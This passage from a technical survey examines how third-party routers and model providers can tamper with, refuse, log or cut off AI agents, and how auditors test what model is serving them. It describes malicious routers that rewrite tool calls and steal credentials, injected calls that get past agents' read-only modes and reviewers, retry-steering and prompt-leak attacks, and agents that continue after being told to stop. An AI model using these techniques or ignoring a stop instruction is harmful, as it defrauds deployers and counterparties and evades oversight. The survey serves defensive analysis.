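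Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for routers that do this among 28 paid routers and 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, they connected a coding agent to each router, gave it programming tasks, and executed every returned tool call in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The sandbox recorded network connections, file changes and unexpected processes. They counted a router as malicious only if it rewrote a tool call to use a command or software package that an attacker controlled.

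One paid router and eight free ones did so. Two of the free routers hid it. One did not attack during the first 50 requests, and the other attacked only agents running without human approval on projects written in Rust or Go. Autonomous agents in enclaves also run without human approval, by design.

The researchers also sent planted credentials through the routers. Someone later used the Amazon cloud keys that had passed through 17 of the free routers, and one free router drained a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50. Whoever used the keys may not have been a router's operator, because anyone further along the chain could have copied them.

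Honest routers can end up in the same position. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and other people's routers began sending traffic through them. The decoys exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 401 of those sessions were running commands without asking for approval. In March 2026, criminals got malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, the code had access to every request and response on the affected systems.

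Wu and colleagues found no such attacks. They asked their 20 routers for code and set-up instructions, screened 3,332 responses for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses, then reviewed every flagged item by hand and found them all harmless. If the responses were independent, the rate of detectable injections would be below 0.09% with 95% confidence, but repeated responses from the same few routers are probably not independent.

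The researchers did find that four routers returned tool calls even though the request had explicitly switched tools off. All 30 calls named a dummy tool that does nothing, and 24 came from one router. The official services never returned such a call. The calls did not recur in the second round, and the researchers could not tell whether the routers had added them or had failed to pass on the restriction.

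| | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Routers | 28 paid, 400 free | 20, all with metered prices |
| Where they found them | Taobao, Xianyu, Shopify shops and public communities, mostly Chinese-language | Chatbot recommendations, community lists and English web searches |
| Requests | A coding agent working through tasks | Separate questions and requests for code |
| Returned tool calls | Executed in a sandbox | Recorded, never executed |
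| Planted credentials | Yes | No |
| Routers with confirmed injections | 9 | 0 |

The two results are compatible. Eight of the nine malicious routers were free, and the later study covered no free ones. If each of the later study's 20 routers had the same 1 in 28 chance of injecting code as the earlier study's paid ones, even a perfect test would find no injections about 48% of the time, because (27/28)²⁰ ≈ 0.48. The later study's test was also less likely to trigger an attack. A single question would not trigger a router programmed to attack only unsupervised agents working on Rust projects, and the test included no credentials to steal.

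Neither study can detect a router that only copies what it reads, unless someone later uses a credential the researchers planted. Both may also have missed routers that misbehave only after a trigger the researchers didn't supply. When an answer has been tampered with, the researchers often cannot tell which router in a chain changed it. Most of the 428 routers came from the cheap end of the market, and the later study does not name its 20. A counterpart who learns that an agent uses a large, well-known router therefore can't use either study's figures to estimate how likely that router is to misbehave.

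### How much one changed field can do

To measure how agents respond to tampering, Luo and colleagues built a router that changes a single field in the model's response and tested it with five leading models. On Agent Security Bench, a collection of tasks for agents in ten lines of work, the change redirected the agent in 89.1% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 61.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 99.4% with MiniMax-M2.5.

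For comparison, the researchers tried prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. The more successful version worked in 42.6% of cases. They note that the two attacks are not directly comparable, because prompt injection works only if the model follows the planted instructions, while a router can change the model's answers directly. Training a model to resist manipulation therefore gives little protection against someone who edits its answers afterwards.

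The tampering can be hard to notice because the agent often still does its job. On a second benchmark, AgentDojo, the router succeeded in 72.5% of cases, and the agents still completed 50.3% of their users' tasks, compared with 11.4% under prompt injection. On programming exercises, 62.4% of the tampered solutions passed the public tests, close to the 65.4% for untouched ones. Of the tampered solutions that passed, 99.7% contained the weakness the router had planted, so an agent that runs tests before acting would have approved them.

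*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment in which a router inserted 400 malicious tool calls into sessions of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The agents blocked none of them, even in their more restrictive modes. Claude Code's planning mode, for instance, is supposed to be read-only, but it enforces this by instructing the model. The router's tool call never went through the model, so the instruction had no effect. Modes with an automatic reviewer also failed, because the reviewer's messages travelled through the same router.

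Adding a list of permitted web domains and software packages stopped 31% to 44% of the malicious calls. Having a second model review the calls over a direct connection stopped 39% to 64%, depending on the reviewing model and how well the router had disguised the call. Between 9% and 53% of the calls the reviewing models blocked were harmless. The experiment used only three programming tasks, so the exact percentages may not apply to other work.

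Both experiments used agents with large reachable sets. Limits in the wrapper's code make that set smaller. Limits written into the prompt only make some answers less likely, and a router can ignore them. A router can also ignore a request to switch tools off, as the four routers with unwanted tool calls showed. The wrapper has to reject such calls itself, and a counterpart who reads the attested code can check whether it does. For choices the wrapper has to leave to the model, both groups of researchers want providers to guarantee the integrity of their output, for example with a signature.

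### Changes at the model provider

These experiments provide no evidence about model providers. Fu and colleagues assume that the provider is honest, and Luo and colleagues exclude providers from their threat model. Zhang and colleagues use the official service as their standard of comparison, as do Wu and colleagues. If a provider secretly replaced its own model, the router's answers and the official answers would change together, so the comparison would not detect the substitution.

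Providers' reports and customers' logs include cases where a model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same. None involves a provider choosing an answer to steer a particular agent. This is weak reassurance, because a customer would struggle to prove such steering and the provider would have little reason to publish it. The known cases do show how easily the text returned under a model's name can change without the caller knowing.

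The best documented case is a series of faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025. According to the company's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), the first fault degraded answers to a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September. A second fault affected Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5. Both affected programs that call Anthropic's API, which could have included an agent in an enclave.

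InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises Anthropic's later technical report. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers and, in the worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. A misconfiguration corrupted some answers during generation, and an error in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, interfered with how the model selected its next words. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and nothing in the incident suggests otherwise. An attested agent would still have had a valid quote, reached the right company and asked for the right model, but it would have acted on faulty answers.

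In spring 2026 Anthropic's coding products got worse for a different reason. As the company explains in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it made three changes to the software around the model:

- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning, which it announced in the product.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, so that the agent carried on while forgetting why it had chosen its course.
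- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader test later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

The last of these was a hidden prompt edit with an unintended effect. Even the provider had trouble finding the causes, because its own use and tests did not at first reproduce the reported problems.

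The changes affected Claude Code and a toolkit for building agents, but not the API. Anthropic shipped the fixes in numbered versions of its software, which suggests that at least some of the faulty code ran on customers' machines. If a deployer had run this software inside an enclave, the attested measurement would have covered that code, and an update would have changed the measurement. The faults of 2025, however, were on Anthropic's servers, so no measurement of the agent could have detected them.

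Providers also sometimes send a request to a different model on purpose. The forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (February 2026) includes a log from a customer who had selected OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the server named the model as GPT-5.2. The log does not show why. An OpenAI statement quoted in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, on the company's forum, confirms that cybersecurity checks were rerouting some users and that the company had not yet added notifications but planned to. Deployers can plan for fallback to a weaker model when the provider announces it openly.

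The forum thread also quotes a separate rule for API customers, under which a suspicious request would return an error message instead of another model's answer. An error is much safer for an autonomous agent because the wrapper can recognise it and stop. The wrapper could also compare the model name in each response with the one it requested. This check would have caught the switch shown in the customer's log, but it works only if the server reports the true name.

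Specifying an exact model version does not guarantee that the API will use it. Google offered a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro under a name ending in 03-25, the date of that version. According to the software company Nanonets, developers noticed in May 2025 that requests for it were going to the version of 6 May. If a deployer had written the March name into an agent's code and published the code for others to verify, the enclave's quote would have correctly identified that code, even though the agent's requests were going to the May version.

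## Filtering, withdrawal of service and logging

A provider can affect an agent without altering the model's answers. It can decline to answer, stop serving the agent, or keep a copy of what the agent sends. Large providers do all three and publish their rules for doing so.

### Filters and refusals

Providers run classifiers alongside their models. These are separate AI systems that check whether a prompt or a partly written answer belongs to a restricted category. If it does, the provider can block the request or pass it to another model.

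When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. Flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious, so they also flagged some harmless requests, but on average they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate varies by agent, and one that reviews security reports will trigger them far more often than one that books hotels.

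Anthropic said it would tell users about every switch. But according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers at outside organisations couldn't readily tell whether they were getting the full model or a lesser one under the same name.

The API handles blocked requests differently from the app. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a blocked API request returns an ordinary success code, an empty answer and the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Another model takes over only if the deployer has requested it. The deployer can name up to three replacements or write "default", which leaves the choice to Anthropic. A counterpart who finds "default" in an agent's attested code can't tell from the code which model will take over.

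The classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Anyone who can supply text that an agent reads can therefore try to provoke a refusal. If the wrapper saves that text in the agent's history, every later prompt will contain it, and the provider may refuse those too.

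Some of the rules could also block requests from a deployer who wants to be transparent. Anthropic's classifiers can refuse prompts that ask the model to write out its internal reasoning, for example in a "reasoning" field in a tool call. A deployer might add such a field so that outsiders could see why the agent acted. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation instead.

### What the wrapper does without an answer

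AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells developers to treat refusals from Fable 5 as a "primary response path" because they are materially more common than with earlier Claude models. A refusal is one more possible response r in the notation of the reachable set. The wrapper's code determines the action W(s, r) that follows, and a counterpart can look up that action in the code.

| Wrapper's rule after a refusal | Result | Weakness |
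|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The treasury agent makes no payment | Suppliers wait |
| Ask the same model again | Possibly an answer | The provider can keep refusing until it likes the answer |
| Ask another model | A different model decides | The counterpart has to trust both |
| Go ahead unless the model objected | The action goes through unchecked | A refusal counts as approval |

A programmer can easily write the last rule by accident. Suppose the wrapper asks a model whether a payment looks fraudulent and blocks the payment if the answer contains "yes". A refusal arrives with a success code and no text, so a wrapper that checks only for errors will find no "yes" and make the payment. A safer wrapper makes the payment only if the answer contains "no".

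A classifier can also stop an answer partway through. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, but a wrapper that carries out each tool call as soon as it arrives may already have made a payment.

Retries have a subtler problem. Suppose the treasury's model is choosing which supplier to pay first, and it would pick supplier A with probability p. A provider that favoured A could refuse every answer that named someone else. If the wrapper asks up to k times and the answers are independent, the chance that it ends up paying A is:

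1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p = 0.1, the chance is 27% with three attempts and 88% with twenty. The named model would have generated every answer that got through. This attack is hypothetical, but a low limit on retries is an easy defence to add, and a counterpart can check for it in the code.

### Retired models and closed accounts

Providers retire products, as OpenAI did when it shut down its Videos API on 24 September 2026. If an agent's code names a retired model, the agent gets no answers until someone changes the name, which also changes the enclave's measurement.

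The deployer has to decide whether anyone can update the agent. If nobody can, the agent will stop working when its model is withdrawn. If someone can, the counterpart has to trust that person, or whatever process governs the updates. Listing several models from different companies in the original code postpones the problem, perhaps for years, but eventually all of them will be withdrawn.

Providers can also close an account. For the Gemini API, Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes a series of steps Google may take: emailing the customer to ask about their use, limiting or suspending access, and, for serious violations, permanently closing access to the API and other Google services. Customers can appeal a suspension or closure.

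The procedure works best when somebody can read the email and fix the agent. The deployers of tee_hee_he supplied its API keys, so a warning would presumably have reached them. But during the week the agent had sole control of its accounts, they could have done little except shut down the machine.

The API account holder can also cut the agent off from the model by cancelling the key or letting the credit run out. A deployer who holds the account keeps this power even after giving up the agent's passwords.

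### The order of 12 June 2026

Three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including those employed by the company. The order also covered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for selected users. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

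Rozenshtein thinks the department most likely relied on export regulations, which allow it to impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The United States had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a serious way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

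About two weeks later, the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement that has since emerged a de facto licensing system. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary" framework for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it.

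An attested agent that relied only on Fable 5 would have had no model for nearly three weeks, while its enclave kept producing valid attestation quotes. Anthropic's automatic fallback would not have helped, because it runs only when a classifier declines a request, so the deployer needs a separate rule for when the model is unavailable.

A provider's reputation is one reason to trust it with an agent, but Anthropic complied with the order even though it disputed the government's reasons. A counterpart therefore has to consider which governments can give the provider orders, as well as what the provider wants. The order only cut off access and did not require Anthropic to change answers or hand over prompts.

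### What the prompts reveal

The enclave hides the prompt from the host, but the wrapper sends it to the API provider, which can read it. The prompt contains most of the information the agent has at a given moment, including any passwords the wrapper puts there. From it, the provider can learn what the agent plans to do, whom it is dealing with and how much it will concede in a negotiation.

Suppose a buyer sends an agent to an auction for a web domain, with instructions to pay at most $80,000. Bids rise in steps of $1,000. The strongest rival gives up after bidding $52,000, and the agent wins at $53,000.

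Suppose the seller has an accomplice who can read the agent's prompts, perhaps an employee of the router service it uses. The accomplice keeps bidding up to $79,000, and the agent wins with a bid of $80,000. The buyer has lost $27,000, although every answer was genuine and the agent stayed within its limit. Without the prompts, the accomplice could have tried the same trick but might have bid too high and left the seller with an unsold domain.

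The wrapper can keep the buyer's $80,000 limit out of the prompt. The model would then decide only whether to continue, and the wrapper would reject any bid above the limit. This works in an auction, where the limit is a simple rule, but less well in a negotiation over price, delivery and warranty together, because the model needs to know what each is worth to the buyer. The wrapper must also keep messages such as "bid rejected, over the limit" out of the history, because the next prompt would then show roughly where the limit is.

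### How long providers keep prompts

Stored logs extend the risk beyond those who can read the live connection to anyone who obtains the logs later. The main providers keep some API traffic to look for misuse. The retention periods below come from OpenAI's guide to its data controls, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, and Google's Gemini rules and separate rules for cloud customers.

| Service | What the provider keeps by default | For how long |
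|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Logs that may contain prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API, most models | No prompts or answers, unless flagged | Up to 2 years if flagged |
| Anthropic API, Fable and Mythos models | All prompts and answers | 30 days, or up to 2 years if flagged |
| Google Gemini API | Prompts, context and answers | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts that need investigation | Up to 90 days |
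| Google Cloud, designated Anthropic and OpenAI models | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |

Anthropic's pages differ on the second row. Its developer documentation says that the company does not keep conversations by default, while its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says only that it deletes them within 30 days. These terms bind only the provider, so a router may keep its own copy indefinitely.

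Some business customers can get zero data retention, under which the provider stores no prompts or answers once it has replied. The agreements have exceptions:

- Anthropic does not offer zero retention for its Fable and Mythos models unless it expressly authorises it. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it for particular models and customers, with written notice.
- Features that need storage fall outside the agreements. With both companies these include uploaded files, batch jobs and agents that the provider hosts.
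- Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years regardless. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material.
- Anthropic may also keep data where the law requires it.

A counterpart usually can't tell from the agent's code which retention arrangement applies. An administrator can turn on retention for an Anthropic workspace through a web page without changing the enclave's measurement.

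### Court orders

A court may also require a provider to keep data it promised to delete. In *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), brought by the *New York Times* and others, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws required it to delete.

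OpenAI told customers the demand covered API content that it would normally delete within 30 days. Customers with zero retention on the API were unaffected because OpenAI had stored nothing to preserve.

OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs for accounts linked to websites that the newspapers had named.

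Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang told OpenAI in March 2026 to produce 88 million output logs in the case. If an agent's deployer had told its counterparts in April 2025 that OpenAI would delete everything within a month, the statement would have been honest when made but probably wrong by June.

### Who reads the logs

Most inspection is automatic. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. However, a small group of approved reviewers can read them for reasons such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Google also allows authorised employees to assess flagged prompts.

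Anthropic and OpenAI are both developing systems that leave stored text with the customer and use software to scan it for misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes one in which the company's staff see only a limited signal about the type of activity. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* objects that a provider's software still has to read the data even if the provider's employees can't. Neither company has said whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a suit against the provider.

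Letting customers keep their own logs is a clear improvement for a bank, but it may weaken the privacy of an attested agent. The agent's API customer is usually its deployer, whom the enclave was supposed to keep out, and a deployer who stores the logs could read the agent's plans and memories without breaching the enclave.

### The case for oversight

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports attempted misuse ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some of it involved credentials stolen from business customers, and Anthropic says this kind of misuse is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

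Anthropic and OpenAI also have a good argument for examining prompts together instead of checking each one and discarding it. An attacker can send hundreds of variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, or spread a job over many accounts so that each part looks innocent. Only someone who can compare the requests will notice these patterns. OpenAI adds that an agent can go wrong during a long task, for instance by continuing after its user has told it to stop.

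This argument is especially strong for agents in enclaves, whose designers have deliberately made them hard to correct. If such an agent starts defrauding people, its deployer may be unable to log in and change its instructions. The host can stop the machine but can't read the agent's reasoning. The model provider is one of the few parties that can both read the agent's plan and refuse to continue it.

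A counterpart may want that oversight, since someone who sends money to an autonomous agent benefits if another party can stop the agent from being used in a scam. The same person might also want the agent to treat both sides of a deal equally, and the provider's rules can interfere with this even if the provider has no interest in the deal.

An agent might arbitrate a dispute over a security audit while holding the disputed fee. The auditor's evidence would include working attack code, because the auditor was hired to find flaws. A cybersecurity classifier may block the model from reading that code. If the wrapper refunds the client when no decision arrives within 30 days, the client then wins by default. A client who understood this could put attack code in its own filing to trigger the block.

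Splitting the fee after 30 days would weaken that incentive, though a party expecting to lose would still gain from a refusal. Sending refused cases to a human arbitrator would be fairer, but then the agent would no longer be the only judge. The deployer could also have the wrapper try several providers until one answers, but that makes it harder to cut off any agent, including a fraudulent one.

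Providers could reduce the conflict by making refusals predictable. Anthropic's categories and visible refusals help, since a wrapper can recognise them and follow a rule that both parties accepted in advance. But according to the comparison of their retention policies, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its specific criteria for judging activity unsafe. A counterpart can therefore check what an agent will do after a refusal, but can't predict which cases the provider will refuse.

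## Testing from outside whether the named model answered

Anyone with an account can test an endpoint by sending it questions and studying the answers. These tests are now cheap and fairly good at catching a router that regularly answers with a cheaper model. They cannot establish where a particular answer came from, which matters most when an agent moves money.

### The hypothesis and three ways to test it

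Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treat the question as a statistical test. Let P_named(y | x) be the probability that the named model gives answer y to prompt x, and let P_actual(y | x) be the same probability for the endpoint. The null hypothesis is that the endpoint is honest:

P_actual(y | x) = P_named(y | x) for every prompt x of the kind users send

A test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags an honest endpoint, and its power is how often it flags a dishonest one. Auditors usually aim for a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the power is also 5%, the test is worthless, because it flags honest and dishonest endpoints equally often.

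Because models answer with some randomness, the auditor has to compare whole distributions. One way is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from a measure k of how similar two answers are, such as the number of positions where they have the same token. If a and a′ are answers from the endpoint, b and b′ are answers from a trusted copy of the named model, and E is the average over many answers, then:

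MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 · E[k(a, b)]

If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from one source do, and the result is zero. Real samples never give exactly zero, so the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and checks whether the true grouping gives an unusually large result. The test needs only text, but from both the endpoint and the trusted copy.

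Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ask the endpoint each question only once. The auditor generates m answers to the same question on their own copy of the model, then scores every answer by how far down the model's list of likely next tokens its words tend to be. The endpoint's answer gets a rank among the others:

r = (number of the m answers with a lower score + U · number with the same score) / m

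U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint runs the named model, r is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so ranks that bunch together reveal a difference. The auditor can use ordinary questions, which a provider will struggle to recognise as a test. But the auditor needs the model's weights to compute the scores, so the method works only for open-weight models.

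The third approach uses log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token. Some APIs return them with the answer, and an auditor who has the model's weights can compute them separately and compare the two sets. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software check, although log-probabilities also vary slightly between software versions and graphics processors. The check also depends on what the provider returns. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, while Anthropic's returned none.

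### Early failures

In April 2025, Cai and colleagues reported poor results for tests based on text alone. They trained classifiers to tell the output of four open-weight models from that of compressed copies, but the classifiers were right between 49% and 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. In earlier work, a similar classifier had told different companies' models apart with about 98% accuracy.

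The researchers also applied the MMD test to a mix of answers from a large Llama model and its compressed copy. The test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, when only 20% of the answers came from the copy.

A compressed copy is the hardest substitute to detect, but it may also be the least harmful. On MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, the large Llama 3 model scored 78.2% and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. A counterpart has more reason to worry about a much weaker model, which is easier to detect.

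The researchers turned off the models' randomness and sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of the same models. The services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies. Differences in hardware and software were probably enough to cause this, so a test that counts every mismatch as substitution will wrongly flag honest providers.

### Allowing for honest differences

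Providers choose how much randomness to use (the temperature), whether to penalise repetition, and which default instructions to add, usually without documenting any of it. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore test whether the answers fit any of a range of legitimate settings. They give each answer a score that shows how surprising the named model would find it:

z = Σ (surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(Σ variance of surprisal)

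The sums run over the answer's tokens, and a token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability. The auditor finds the one temperature at which the scores balance around zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. A provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together, so this adjustment removes most of their effect, but a substitute model produces individual answers that remain odd at any temperature.

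The researchers tried this test on 26 endpoints they had classed as honest, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They also built mixtures in which a substitute model gave 10% of the answers. With 200 requests, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Given the same allowance for honest variation, the MMD and rank-based tests caught none of the 10% mixtures they were tried on. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and used a few minutes of graphics-processor time.

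The test's one serious blind spot was in longer answers, where it almost never detected a switch to the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. The test also requires the model's weights, so it can't be used on the closed models that many agents use.

The method that Miao and colleagues published in the same month needs only text. It asks an endpoint to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so one may choose 7 far more often than another does. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with a stored record of the official service's choices. Across all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another, the average p-value was about 0.005 or lower. Auditing each of four models cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

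This test can work on a closed model, but it detects many changes besides substitution. Miao and colleagues kept GPT-6 Sol as the model and changed its settings, for instance by giving it a persona or a long irrelevant introduction, and the test rejected the model every time. Some smaller changes, such as telling DeepSeek's model to answer directly, also led to rejection in nearly every audit.

### Testing tool choices instead of text

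Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured how often hidden instructions cause false alarms in text tests. They added each of three system prompts to five small open-weight models without changing the weights, so any alarm in these 15 cases was false. The MMD test raised 10 false alarms and the rank-based test raised 8. For three of the models, a system prompt of a single space was enough to trigger the MMD test.

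Their own test raised one false alarm. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as sending an email through Gmail, Outlook or Yahoo, and records which one the model picks, 50 times in each of 20 situations. Models have stable preferences among equivalent tools, and a hidden prompt that changes a model's wording often leaves these preferences intact. The test told apart the two models in all 630 pairs formed from 36 open-weight models.

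Wang and colleagues also compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the same models on OpenAI's own API, and all nine matched. This is some reassurance about OpenRouter, but the test can miss partial substitution. In a separate experiment, an endpoint labeled as GPT-5.4 passed even though it answered 60% of requests with GPT-5.4-mini and only 40% with GPT-5.4.

A test of model identity should ignore hidden prompts, but this means it doesn't protect an agent's counterpart from them. A router that adds an instruction to favour one supplier would probably pass, because the model would still choose the same email tools. A text test is more likely to flag the instruction, but it would flag a harmless greeting in the same way.

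### Proofs for a sample of requests

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, replace guesswork about text with proofs from the provider. They rely on verifiable computation, a family of methods that lets one party prove it ran a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. The scheme works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the model's weights, which commits it to that model without revealing it.
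2. With every answer, it sends a hash of the scores the model gave to possible next tokens.
3. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, waits for an answer, then asks for a proof.
4. The provider recalculates the scores at full precision, following the same choice of tokens, and proves how far the original scores were from the new ones.

Rounding errors produce small distances, while a different model produces large ones. In the researchers' tests, the proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. But the provider needs to prove only a few answers, and the routine record-keeping reduced its capacity by at most about 1%.

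Suppose the provider cheats on a share α of requests, and an audit of a dishonest answer exposes it with probability d. To keep the chance of missing the cheating down to η, the auditor needs this many audits:

N = ln η / ln(1 − α · d)

With α = 10%, d = 1% and η = 5%, N is about 3,000, however many requests the provider handles.

Outsiders cannot run this scheme by themselves, because only the provider of a closed model has the weights. The provider has to publish the commitment, keep the records and produce the proofs. The scheme lets the provider keep its model secret, and the auditor no longer needs a separate copy. A provider that wanted to hide substitution could decline to take part, though its refusal might make customers suspicious.

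Guo and colleagues designed the scheme to catch a provider that cuts costs, and they assume it cheats on at least a tenth of requests. Someone who wants to steer one treasury might alter only one answer in a million. Even if auditing an altered answer always exposed it, 3,000 random audits would have only a 0.3% chance of finding the alteration.

An agent could ask for a proof of the one answer it cares about. In the researchers' tests, a single proof exposed a smaller substitute model between 42% and 99% of the time, but exposed a compressed copy only about 1% to 10% of the time. In the published algorithm, the provider also chooses the random seed for each answer, so it could rerun the genuine model until the model picked the provider's preferred supplier, then give a valid proof of that answer. The researchers exclude attacks that raise the provider's costs, which is reasonable for billing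 fraud but not for theft from an agent.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a lighter scheme that also needs the provider's help. The scheme makes certain words slightly more likely in the summaries of a model's reasoning, and only an auditor with a secret key can detect this. The check covers only the summary, so the answer could come from a different model.

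### What an agent's counterpart still cannot learn

Testers of a closed model can usually compare its answers only with those from the provider's own service, which is enough to check a router but not the provider. Stored answers from earlier months can reveal that something has changed. They can't show that the provider was serving the named model to begin with, and an announced update would look much the same as a secret one.

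Fresh, secret questions make it harder for a provider to give tests special treatment. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one on 48 of their tool questions. The small model passed the test on those questions but failed on 12 it had not seen. However, a provider can also recognise accounts. An auditor who tests from their own account learns how the provider treats that account, but the provider may treat the agent's account differently.

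The wrapper could run the tests itself, using the agent's own account, and a counterpart could confirm this from the attested code. The test questions would have to resemble the agent's normal prompts. For an open-weight model, an auditor might avoid test questions by applying Mei and colleagues' method to the answers the agent has already acted on. The auditor would first need to recalibrate the method for the agent's prompts, and the deployer would have to let the auditor read the agent's history.

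An endpoint could pass every test and still forge the one answer that leads the agent to send money. Mei and colleagues' test flags an endpoint only when more than five to eight answers in 200 look odd, depending on the setting. One forged answer adds at most one to that count, and a forged choice of supplier may add nothing because it may not look odd.

Statistical tests still help a deployer choose a router, and regular audits make large-scale model substitution riskier for the seller. But to trust a particular payment, the counterpart needs either a proof attached to the answer that led to it or a wrapper that prevents any one provider from deciding alone.

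### Acting only when several providers agree

The earlier rule for the treasury agent, which requires two of three providers to request the same transfer, extends to k of n providers. Any k providers acting together can force any payment the wrapper allows. A smaller group can force a payment only if at least one honest provider also requests it, which limits the group to much less than the full reachable set.

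Requiring models to agree has a drawback, because honest models also disagree. In the last column below, each honest model independently picks supplier A, the best choice, with an assumed probability of 70%.

| Rule | Providers needed to force a payment | Providers needed to block all payments | Chance that honest models pay A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider decides | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| Both of two must agree | 2 | 1 | 49% |
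| Two of three must agree | 2 | 2 | 78% |
| All three must agree | 3 | 1 | 34% |

Requiring two out of three looks like the best compromise for the treasury. It resists one dishonest provider, keeps working if one provider refuses or shuts down, and pays the right supplier slightly more often than one model would. Requiring all three protects better against theft, but then any one of them could stop every payment.

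The table counts only independent providers. If the wrapper reaches all three models through one router, the router can write all three answers and the protection disappears. Three resellers might also buy from the same source. The wrapper should connect directly to each provider and check its certificate. Open collusion between large competitors over one small treasury seems unlikely, but a government with authority over all of them could give each the same order.

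Using more providers also lets more parties read what the agent sends. In the auction example, a leak from any one of the three would be enough to reveal the buyer's limit.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found signs of shared errors between OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, though this part of the study was small and exploratory.

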